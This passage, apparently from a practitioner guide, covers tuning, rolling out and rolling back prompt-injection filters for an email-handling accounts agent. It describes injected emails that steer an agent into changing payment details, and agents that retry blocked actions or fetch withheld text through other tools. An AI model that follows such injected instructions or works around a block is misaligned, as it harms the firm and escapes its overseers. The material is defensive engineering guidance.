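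Recalibration doesn't recover missed attacks either. The common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw output by a constant chosen on labelled examples. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, applied it to the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. The average attack probability the classifier gave to the attacks it missed rose from 0.01 to 0.29, but it still missed the same 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling doesn't change how the inputs rank, so an attack that ranked below harmless text still ranks below it.

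Fortunately, the operator doesn't need an exact probability for each input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The operator can divide scores into a few bands and count. The log supplies the harmless inputs in each band and the planted attacks supply the rest. The invented filter, which catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs at 0.80, might look like this:

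| Score | Share of attacks | Share of harmless inputs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 40% | 0.1% | 400 to 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 40% | 0.9% | 44 to 1 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 |
| Below 0.60 | 10% | 94% | 1 to 9 |

A flag from this filter is, on average, 80 to 1 evidence of an attack, but a flag with a score of 0.81 is only about half as strong. On a channel that requires 60 to 1 evidence, blocking is justified only for scores of 0.95 or higher, although the average would suggest blocking every flagged input. Sixty planted attacks are too few to estimate the strength of evidence for more than three or four score bands.

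Long documents may need their own thresholds. Some filters score a document in overlapping windows and flag it if any window scores high enough. With a 1% false-positive rate per window, a harmless 2,000-word document of 402 windows has a 98% chance of being flagged, according to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026). If errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate for the whole document requires a rate of about 0.0025% per window. Some filters have no good threshold for difficult text. Shire and Kim found that DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged at least 15.5% of their hard harmless prompts at every threshold where it caught half of the attacks.

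### Which level to block first

Blocking should start where it needs the least evidence and the log contains the most attacks. At the accounts desk, that is email sent directly by strangers. Reviewers confirmed 28 attacks among 8,000 of these emails, and the filter caught 90% of the attacks planted there, so about 1 email in 250 is an attack. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false block, blocking is justified when a flag is at least about 2.5 times as likely on an attack as on a legitimate email. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm, a flag must be about 25 times as likely. The filter flags 90% of attacks and 0.4% of legitimate emails on this channel, so a flag is about 225 times as likely on an attack.

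The case for blocking email from known customers is less clear. The log contains two confirmed attacks in 50,000 emails, so the firm needs evidence of about 250 to 1 to justify blocking, and a flag provides about 450 to 1. But with only two attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 200,000, and the evidence needed could be from 70 to 1 to 2,000 to 1. A flag may not be enough, so holding a customer's flagged email for review makes more sense than blocking it. Blocking forwarded email should wait until the software can separate the bookkeeper's words from the rest, because a flag there provides only about 8 to 1.

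Attacks on the owner's and colleagues' channels are so rare that it may seem the firm should exempt them altogether. Blocking the finance manager while she is dealing with an incident could even make the incident worse.

Email services have tried such exemptions. Microsoft found that lists of allowed senders and domains were too broad and did more harm than good. Its email service now quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing even when the sender is on an organisation's allowed list. It still offers an exception for mailboxes where security teams study unfiltered mail, and an agent should never read one of those mailboxes. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate for high-confidence phishing, without giving the figure. The policy depends on that low rate, so an injection filter with a high false-positive rate wouldn't justify the same treatment.

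Exempting the owner's channel also fails to account for the harm its messages can do. Suppose a colleague's message can lead the agent to change payment details, and a missed attack there does 1,000 times as much harm as a false block. The evidence needed then falls from 1,000:1 to 100:1, which the invented filter provides at scores of 0.95 and above. The filter should therefore score and log every message from colleagues, and a high score should pause the few requests that could do serious damage. This won't stop a thief who takes over a colleague's account and asks for a payment in ordinary words, so the approval step has to catch that request.

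### A middle band for review

A filter with two thresholds passes low-scoring inputs, blocks high-scoring ones and sends those in between for review. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the thresholds for unequal costs. If a review costs $r$ and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest policy is to pass the input when

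$$p < \frac{r}{M}$$

and to block it when

$$p > 1-\frac{r}{c}$$

The middle band exists only if $r$ is less than $cM/(c+M)$. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, reviewing is worthwhile only if a review is at least slightly less bad than a false block.

Lan et al. used illustrative penalties of 1 for a false block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With these penalties, the filter should pass anything with less than a 0.5% chance of being an attack and block anything with more than a 50% chance. The table applies these limits to the score bands and the attack rates at the accounts desk, with an assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 for input from colleagues.

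| Score | Stranger (1 in 250) | Known customer (1 in 25,000) | Colleague (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 62%: block | 1.6%: review | 0.4%: pass |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 15%: review | 0.2%: pass | 0.04%: pass |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.8%: review | Under 0.01%: pass | Under 0.01%: pass |
| Below 0.60 | 0.04%: pass | Under 0.01%: pass | Under 0.01%: pass |

If the supplier's email gets the stranger level, its score of 0.91 now sends it to a reviewer, whereas a single threshold of 1% would have blocked it. The customer's new delivery address scores 0.62 and goes through.

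The middle band contains 5.9% of strangers' harmless email, so staff review about 36 harmless messages a week. Taking dangerous tools away from the strangers' channel also reduces this work, because a miss then does less harm. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false block, the band's lower limit rises to 5%, and staff review about six harmless messages a week.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who have to approve every action eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The formula accounts for this only if the operator raises $r$ or allows for the reviewer's mistakes.

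Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the two designs directly in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, published in November. Jev is a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used it to screen 970 prompts for a small chat model, 720 of them labelled harmful and 250 safe. In the two-threshold version, the chat model answered the prompts in the middle band, and Jev then checked the answers.

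| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| One threshold at 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% of prompts |
| One threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Two thresholds, 0.60 and 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% of prompts |

The original two-threshold set-up refused far fewer safe prompts than a single threshold of 0.50. But raising the single threshold to 0.765 matched that refusal rate and let fewer harmful prompts through. Tuning both thresholds together did slightly better still.

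That last advantage disappeared in a fairer test. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of safe prompts to be refused, and tested them on the other 40%. Both designs let through 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones. The best two-threshold policy on the tuning data had no middle band.

The review step was also weak. It blocked 13 answers, and a human checker judged six of them safe. The reviewer was the same model that had scored the prompts, and it was given each answer without the question.

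The study tested harmful requests to a chat model, so its rates don't cover injections in an agent's tool results. It still gives an operator good reason to tune a single threshold first and add a review band only if the band helps on new data.

Lan and colleagues tested the two-threshold design on prompt injection, pairing each of three filters with a language model as the reviewer. For the system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, each filter had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and the system still blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. These results were largely due to the reviewer, which the researchers had set to miss as few attacks as possible. At that setting, it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in a calibration test.

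These results shouldn't be used to set thresholds, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. Under the study's own penalties for errors, the three systems had an average penalty of 1.35 to 1.39 per input at the 1% target, while blocking every input would have averaged only 0.12. In a real mailbox, where nearly everything is harmless, blocking everything would be a very bad policy.

### What happens after a block

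The accounts desk can send every first-time sender the same acknowledgement, with a phone number for urgent matters, so that the reply doesn't reveal to attackers whether the filter stopped their email. It should do so only when the email passes DMARC; otherwise it will reply to people whose addresses were forged. When the filter holds a known customer's email, the desk can tell the customer that a member of staff will read it before the agent does. An employee whose request is held should see which request it was and who is reviewing it.

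Someone other than the sender should decide appeals over held emails, and the agent should have no part in the decision. By default, Microsoft lets only administrators release quarantined malware and high-confidence phishing. Microsoft also found that users were 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine, so held emails shouldn't go in a folder that the bookkeeper or the agent reads.

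Releasing an email should release only that email, and its text should keep the stranger tag. If a customer's messages keep raising false alarms, the firm may need a standing exception, which should expire. Microsoft's exceptions for addresses and domains last 30 days by default, and during that time its system removes or extends them. Its exceptions for spoofed senders never expire by default, so an administrator has to remember to check them.

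Every successful appeal identifies a false alarm, but a stranger whose question goes unanswered will often try another firm instead of appealing, so a lack of appeals is very weak evidence that there were no false alarms.

After the filter withholds a tool result, the agent can continue without it or stop. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library withholds the content and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, but a developer can choose to halt the run instead. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an outside service can check each tool call. If the service blocks a call, the agent stops immediately and tells the user that their message is blocked.

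Continuing after a block is usually better when the agent is only reading. If the filter withholds one of twelve emails, the agent can summarise the other eleven and report that one was withheld. Halting is safer when the missing text could change a payment or a message to an outsider.

Results from tools that change something need special handling. If the filter withholds a payment confirmation, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. OpenAI's software kit for building agents lets a filter replace a tool's result with a message. The message should state that the tool ran and that the filter withheld its output. The code around the tool should write this message, since only that code can check whether the payment went through.

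An agent may also look for a way around a block. *Anthropic's Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions. After a block, the agent tries a different approach, and if it keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a request for permission. An input filter needs a similar limit, so that a person takes over if the agent requests the same withheld email three times or tries to fetch its contents through another tool.

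### Raising the share of traffic

Blocking can begin with a randomly chosen share of senders, and each sender stays in the same group. If the share is too small, the operator will see too few false blocks to learn from. The accounts desk gets about 615 emails a week directly from strangers. If the filter blocks for a tenth of these senders and has a 0.4% false-positive rate, it will make about one false block a month. Blocking for half of them would produce more than one a week.

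A partial rollout leaves some senders' emails unblocked, and an attacker with several addresses will soon find one that works. Blocking should therefore expand from half to all of the email from strangers within a few weeks. It can expand more slowly for customers' email, because attacks there are rarer and a false block may damage a relationship.

Microsoft removed its exemptions for trusted senders one type at a time so that the change wouldn't surprise customers. The firm should likewise tell staff before each step, so that they know where to appeal when the filter first blocks a message.

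### When the filter breaks or runs late

When the filter is down, the chance that an input is an attack is the base rate. If 1 in 250 emails from strangers is an attack and a miss costs $50, letting one through costs 20 cents on average. If an hour's delay costs 10 cents, the firm should queue strangers' email until the filter recovers. If 1 in 25,000 emails from known customers is an attack and a miss costs $500, letting one through costs 2 cents on average. That is less than the cost of the delay, so customers' email should fail open, meaning it goes through unfiltered. Colleagues' ordinary requests should also fail open, but payment changes should wait for approval.

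That reasoning applies to a general outage. If one email makes the filter crash or time out while others go through normally, an attacker may have designed that email to cause the failure, so the firm should hold it whatever the sender's trust level.

Vendors tend to have filters fail open, meaning that requests go through when the filter is unavailable. TrueFoundry recommends this setting for most routes because, under strict enforcement, an outage at the filter's provider also takes down the customer's application. Copilot Studio lets a tool call proceed if the outside service doesn't answer within one second, unless the administrator chooses to block it. Microsoft's description covers a preview version, so this behavior may change.

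A short deadline combined with a slow filter can switch off protection without anyone noticing. Lan and colleagues measured these delays per input:

| Filter | Average | Slowest 5% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.04 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Jev | 0.19 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Language model judge | 3.9 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

Half of the judge's answers took about 3.5 seconds or more. With a one-second deadline that fails open, the judge would answer too late to stop at least half of the attacks, however accurate it was. It would also add about 78 seconds to a task with 20 inputs, compared with less than a second for Prompt Guard 2.

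Sending only doubtful inputs to the judge saves most of that time. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) suggests two ways to choose how many to send. The operator can set a limit on delay and choose the safest threshold that stays within it, or set a security target and choose the fastest threshold that meets it. In the paper's tests, sending more inputs to the judge stopped helping after a certain point.

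Running the filter alongside the agent also hides the filter's delay. OpenAI recommends this when speed matters more than wasted work, and recommends making the agent wait when starting it before the check finishes would be too expensive or risky. An agent with tools can act before the filter finishes, so it should wait until the filter has checked any text written by an outsider.

### A promotion table for the accounts desk

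The table lists the gates for the accounts-desk agent, which also answers customers' support questions. It has three trust levels, and the owner counts as a colleague. All the numbers are illustrative. A false block costs $5 and a review costs $2.50. The cost of a miss is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that the model follows the attacker's instructions. That chance is higher when the text arrives under a colleague's name.

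| | Strangers | Known customers | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage after promotion | Block at 0.95 or higher; hold from 0.80 | Hold at 0.95 or higher | Hold payment changes and files for new recipients at 0.95 or higher; log the rest |
| Attack rate | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a miss | $50 (1 in 200 × $10,000) | $500 (1 in 200 × $100,000) | $5,000 (1 in 20 × $100,000) |
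| Cost of a false alarm | $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Detection test | 50 of 60 planted attacks score 0.80 or higher | 23 of 60 score 0.95 or higher | 23 of 60 score 0.95 or higher |
| False-alarm limit | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% of the requests it can hold |
| Minimum sample | 375 harmless inputs, at most 5 flagged | 5,250, at most 5 flagged | 2,100, at most 5 flagged |
| Person who signs | Accounts supervisor | Finance manager | Finance manager and a director |
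| Condition for reversal | More than 69 false alarms in four weeks | More than 30 | More than 2 |

The false-alarm limit is the rate at which false alarms cost as much as the filter saves. If $k$ is the cost of one false alarm, the limit is

$$f_{\max} = d \times \frac{M}{k} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

For $d$, the table uses the lower end of the 95% interval that the detection test guarantees, which is 70% for strangers and 25% for the other two levels. The strangers' limit is therefore $0.7 \times 10 \times 1/249$, or 2.8%. This calculation counts every false alarm as a block, although the filter holds some of those emails instead of blocking them.

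The minimum sample is large enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, even with five false alarms. A filter whose true rate is half the limit would fail this test about four times in ten, so a larger sample is worth having. The reversal figures come from applying each limit to four weeks of traffic, assuming that colleagues make about 400 requests of the two kinds in that time.

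Who signs depends on the size of the possible loss. The supervisor can accept a $10,000 risk, but a $100,000 risk needs the finance manager's signature. She uses the colleagues' channel and every false alarm there would affect her, so a director also signs for that level.

Strangers' direct email passes these gates and is ready for blocking. The filter caught 54 of 60 planted attacks there, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It raises too many false alarms on forwarded email and misses too many attacks in the invoicing notifications, so both stay in monitoring mode. Colleagues' requests can't move to blocking yet because nobody has planted attacks in the staff chat.

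The limit for customers' email is the least certain, because the estimated attack rate is based on only two attacks. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, the filter can hold at most 0.025% of customers' harmless email before it costs more than it saves. A filter that holds 0.1% would then cost four times as much as it saves. Turning on blocking in that case would cause about 15 unnecessary reviews a month and cost the firm less than $40.

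## Updating the filter and returning to an earlier stage

The results that justify blocking strangers' direct email apply only to the filter, agent and traffic that the firm tested, and all three change. The operator therefore needs a safe way to replace the filter and written conditions for making it less strict again.

### Why evidence expires

| What changes | What the firm no longer knows | What to repeat |
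|---|---|---|
| The filter | Both error rates | Stored harmless inputs and planted attacks |
| The agent's model | How often a missed attack succeeds | Planted attacks in staging, with the filter off |
| A tool or its output format | Both error rates on that channel | Planted attacks and harmless results in the new format |
| The people who write in | The false-positive rate | A count from the latest log |
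| The attacks | The detection rate | New planted attacks, based on recent incidents |

The agent itself may change most often. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber runs in front of customer-facing agents. The filter uses lists of what each agent should and shouldn't handle. They note that the agents' prompts, tools and data sources change frequently, so the lists have to change too. If the accounts-desk agent started issuing refunds, such a filter might flag every refund request until somebody added refunds to the agent's list.

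Replacing the agent's model doesn't change the scores of a filter that reads only text, but it changes the expected harm from a missed attack. The promotion table is for a model assumed to follow 1 in 200 of the strangers' attacks it reads. If a new model follows 1 in 50, the expected harm from each miss is four times as high, and the firm should accept more false alarms to prevent one.

Other filters, such as PVDetector, read the internal activity of a language model, so their scores can shift when that model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested simple filters of this kind for detecting harmful prompts. They set each filter's threshold for 1% false positives, then replaced the model without changing the threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. In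 the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a task with 20 inputs, that would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 18% to 96%, if errors are independent.

Measuring how well the filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones would not have revealed this, because the ranking hardly changed. The scores of harmless prompts had moved past the unchanged threshold. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose the threshold again, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase.

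The stored prompts then need protection, because high-scoring attacks among them raise the threshold. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 stored prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score. When 1% of the set was attacks chosen for their high scores, the new threshold was so high that the filter caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A text filter has the same weakness if the operator sets its threshold this way, so someone should read the twenty or so highest-scoring texts before each threshold reset.

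A new threshold won't help if the filter can't tell the new attacks from harmless text. Biswas re-tuned the three classifiers' thresholds on harmless documents of the same kind that hid the attacks, and the classifiers still missed between 68% and 100% of the indirect attacks. A firm whose filter has this problem needs new rules or a different filter.

New kinds of text can cause a filter to flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for harmful requests that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. In a set of role-play prompts drawn mostly from real traffic over the next three months, the filter flagged 67% of the harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests.

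### Updates that the vendor makes

A firm that buys its filter may not know when the filter changes. In *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS says that it periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, that the updates apply automatically, and that customers should keep testing. In *Deploy your guardrail*, AWS says that a developer can save a snapshot of a guardrail, called a version, but doesn't promise that this also freezes the underlying models. The operator should assume that the same version may judge the same email differently next month.

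Automatic updates can protect against new attacks without any work by the firm, and a small firm may well prefer them to a filter that nobody maintains. But the firm may be unable to run the old models alongside the new ones or go back to them. If an update goes badly, the firm can change the guardrail's settings, switch it to detect mode or use another filter.

An operator can detect silent updates by sending a fixed set of perhaps 200 texts through the filter every morning. Without an update, a classifier should normally give each text the same score as the day before. Texts that score close to the threshold are the most useful, because a small change moves them across it first. A language model judge may vary from run to run, so its operator has to compare averages.

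The test shows only that something changed, so the operator has to repeat the planted attacks and recount the false alarms to learn whether the filter got better or worse. The test also would not reveal a setting that never worked, like the trust ranking in Aegis.

### Cisco's release system

*Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates the filters it runs for customers. Cisco never edits a version after releasing it. It installs each new version alongside the old one, and a central program sends each customer's requests to one or the other. Cisco can move a customer back by changing where the program sends that customer's requests, without having to rebuild an old filter during an emergency.

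Pattern rules take a fast path through three environments:

1. In Cisco's internal data warehouse, the new rules run over every stored prompt. Staff inspect each difference from the old rules' results.
2. In staging, the complete filter rescans a large set of prompts. The classifiers haven't changed, so their scores come from storage and the scan is quick and cheap.
3. In production, Cisco releases the rules to customers gradually. It can add a shadow deployment first, in which the new version judges live traffic but only records its verdicts.

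Classifiers, and the logic that combines their results with the rules, take eight steps over several days to weeks:

1. Developers commit the change, which creates a new version of the filter.
2. They install it in test environments beside the current version.
3. They run it on a selected set of prompts.
4. Threat analysts and the model's owners review the differences between the two versions.
5. Staff adjust the pattern rules to correct systematic errors.
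6. Once the remaining problems are within acceptable limits, Cisco puts the new version into shadow deployment.
7. Staff analyse its results, using synthetic or older prompts where they can't see customers' own.
8. Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually and keeps the option of moving them back.

Rules and classifiers have different update paths because a new rule has a fairly predictable effect, while a retrained classifier can change its score for any text, including text nobody thought to test. A rule can therefore protect customers against a new attack while the classifier is still in training.

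Cisco bases the release decision on changes in the false-positive rate at the threshold, the detection rate and the flag rate. The first two require labelled inputs. The flag rate doesn't, so it is available at once, but it can hide a lot. Suppose the accounts desk runs a new version in shadow deployment for two weeks (the figures are invented):

| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
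| Old version flags | 45 | 17 |
| Old version passes | 19 | 30,700 |

The old version flagged 62 inputs and the new one flagged 64, but they disagreed on 36. Reviewers can compare the versions by labelling only those 36 inputs, which takes a little over an hour at two minutes each. If the 17 inputs that only the old version flagged include three attacks, and the 19 that only the new one flagged include none, the firm should keep the old version.

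Shadow deployment has two limitations. Attacks that both versions miss don't appear among the disagreements, so the operator still has to plant some attacks. The version in force also determines which inputs reach the new version. If it blocks the third tool result and the agent stops, there is no fourth result for the new version to check.

Swanda and colleagues write that use by Cisco's customers has validated the system, but they publish no error rates, response times or counts of rollbacks. They describe a good procedure to copy, though they give no evidence of how many attacks or false alarms it prevents.

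Automation can speed up updates to classifiers. Sangfor's system writes training examples for a new threat and retrains the filter in 16 to 24 hours, which used to take its staff 40 to 90 hours. It trains every version from the same base model, so a bad version doesn't affect the next one. A version passes if its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision on a scale of 0 to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

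That gate is too loose for an agent's operator to copy unchanged. A filter trained on one of the mixes that Ming and colleagues tried flagged 8% of harmless gambling-related text and still scored 94, a point short. The gate needs a separate limit on false positives. It should also compare each version with the best earlier one, since repeated small losses against the previous version could add up, though they didn't in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report.

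Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat at the start of the process, partly so that attackers can't feed the filter misleading examples. After the first month, a detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) retrained on its own labels without human help. Over ten months of dated prompts, it performed as well as a detector trained on correct labels throughout. The prompts were jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules, so the result may not apply to injections in tool results.

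Even with faster training, the accounts desk would need nearly five weeks of live traffic to collect the 3,000 harmless emails from strangers that could show a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

### What a bad update can cost

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, it released new matching rules that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

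According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the rules, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

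A type of rule introduced in February had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's tests and the first four releases let the 21st field match anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value and ran normally. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows.

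CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own staff, but it did not do this for its rules. The company trusted the July rules partly because earlier ones had worked, although none of those had used the field that failed. It has since started releasing rules to a small group first, waiting between stages, and letting customers choose where and when to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed.

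A filter rule that mistakenly matches every email stops the agent's work as quickly as a computer crash would, though it is unlikely to cause one. Even an urgent rule should first run on stored mail, and it can start by holding matching emails instead of blocking them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for language models that takes two sensible precautions. If a component can't load a new policy, it keeps the last one that worked. Administrators can also see both the saved policy and the one in force, so they don't mistake a saved change for a live one.

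### When to step back

If a new version raises too many false alarms, the firm should restore the old version and keep blocking. If the old version also raises too many on current traffic, the firm should move the channel from blocking to holding, or to monitoring if staff can't keep up with the held mail. Returning to an earlier stage doesn't help when the filter starts missing attacks, so the firm should instead remove the agent's dangerous tools until somebody has repaired the filter.

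The limits below are suggestions for direct email from strangers:

| Warning sign | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in flags | Three standard deviations above the expected count | Keep blocking and look for the cause |
| Overturned blocks | The reversal limit in the promotion table | Restore the old version, or hold instead of blocking |
| Failed planted tests | Four misses in a weekly set of ten | Restore the old version and remove dangerous tools |
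| Filter outages | More than 1% of a day's inputs unscreened | Queue strangers' email until the filter recovers |

A filter that catches 90% of attacks will miss four or more out of ten about 1.3% of the time, so the third limit should cause a false alarm about once every year and a half. If the detection rate fell to 60%, the test would detect the drop in about 62% of weeks.

The limit on flags has to allow for ordinary variation. If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an expected count of $\mu$, the limit is

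$$\mu + 3\sqrt{\mu}$$

For a filter that normally raises 40 flags a day, this gives $40 + 3 \times 6.32$, or about 59. The count will reach 59 by chance about once a year. A count of 21 or lower, three standard deviations below the mean, is also worth checking, because a disconnected filter raises no flags.

The accounts desk had 400 flags in three months, or about 4.4 a day, which puts its daily limit at 11. If flags doubled, the count would reach 11 on only about a quarter of days. A weekly count works better. The desk expects about 31 flags a week, so its weekly limit is 48, and if flags doubled, the count would reach 48 in about 96% of weeks.

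In practice, flags tend to cluster, for instance when one long email thread sets off the filter ten times. The operator can check for this by calculating the variance of the daily counts in the monitoring log, which should be about equal to the mean under the Poisson model. If the mean is 40 but the variance is 120, the standard deviation is about 11 and the limit should be 73. Month-end traffic needs its own expected count.

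### Attack or fault?

When flags jump from 40 to 80 in a day, the queue grows, staff complain, and raising the threshold looks like the obvious remedy. If the cause is an attack, a higher threshold lets more of it through. An attacker could even send crude attacks in bulk to provoke that response. The filter should stay as strict as it was until someone has made four checks:

- Run the fixed test set. If the scores of stored texts have changed, so has the filter.
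- Look for recent changes to the agent and its tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in the logs, which makes this a quick search.
- Find out where the extra flags come from. A rise on every channel at once suggests a fault in the filter, while a rise from a few new senders suggests an attack.
- Read 20 of the flagged inputs, chosen at random.

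The last check is usually the most informative. At the accounts desk's precision of 7.5%, 40 flags would normally include about three attacks. If a fault added 40 harmless flags, a sample of 20 from the 80 would probably contain one attack or none. If the 40 extra flags were all attacks, the sample would contain about 11. Reading 20 flags takes about 40 minutes, and that delay does less harm than loosening the filter during an attack.

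If the sample is nearly all harmless, the operator can loosen the filter only for the text responsible. For example, if the invoicing system changes its layout, the operator can loosen the filter for text from that system and keep the old rules for strangers' email. If the sample is full of attacks, the operator should also check what the agent has been doing. The survey lists unusual patterns of tool calls as one trigger for a rollback, and a sudden rise in attempts to email new recipients would suggest that some attacks are getting past the filter.

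### Renewing and revoking trust

The evidence behind a trust level also goes out of date. The firm may have checked a customer's address two years ago, and since then she may have changed jobs and left the mailbox to someone else.

Approvals should therefore expire. A contractor's approval can end with the contract, and a known customer can drop to the stranger level after a year without an order. Renewing the customer's approval takes little work. When the customer next writes, a colleague gets a summary of the message, checks the customer's identity and renews the approval. Colleagues' trust levels can be tied to single sign-on, as long as the software checks each time that the account is still active and doesn't rely on a copied list.

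An account takeover calls for faster action. Suppose a thief gets into the bookkeeper's chat account on 3 October and she notices on 9 October. The firm should:

1. drop the account to the stranger level, along with any account that shares a session with it;
2. end its open sessions and cancel its queued and scheduled requests;
3. find everything the agent saved or changed because of messages from that account since the last time someone can be sure the bookkeeper was using it;
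4. review every approval the account gave to other people.

Provenance tags make the third step possible only if they record sources as well as trust levels. Under the least-trusted-part rule, lowering the level of one source lowers the level of every text that drew on it. If the thief got the agent to save a new address for a supplier, that entry drops to the stranger level, and the mail tool requires confirmation before using it. If the tag records only "approved colleague", nobody can separate the thief's entries from those of other staff.

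The bookkeeper can regain her trust level once she has proved her identity again, for instance in person. Anything the account sent between 3 and 9 October should stay at the stranger level until she has confirmed each item.

Old approvals also need a regular review, perhaps every three months. Any approval the reviewer doesn't renew should lapse, because people who only have to object to entries on a long list tend to approve them all. The list should show who gave each approval, why, and when the account last used it. It should also cover group chats, command rights, linked accounts and exceptions to the filter, since software such as OpenClaw keeps several of these separately. After the review, the operator can send messages on every channel from a test account that has just lost its approval and check that the agent ignores them.
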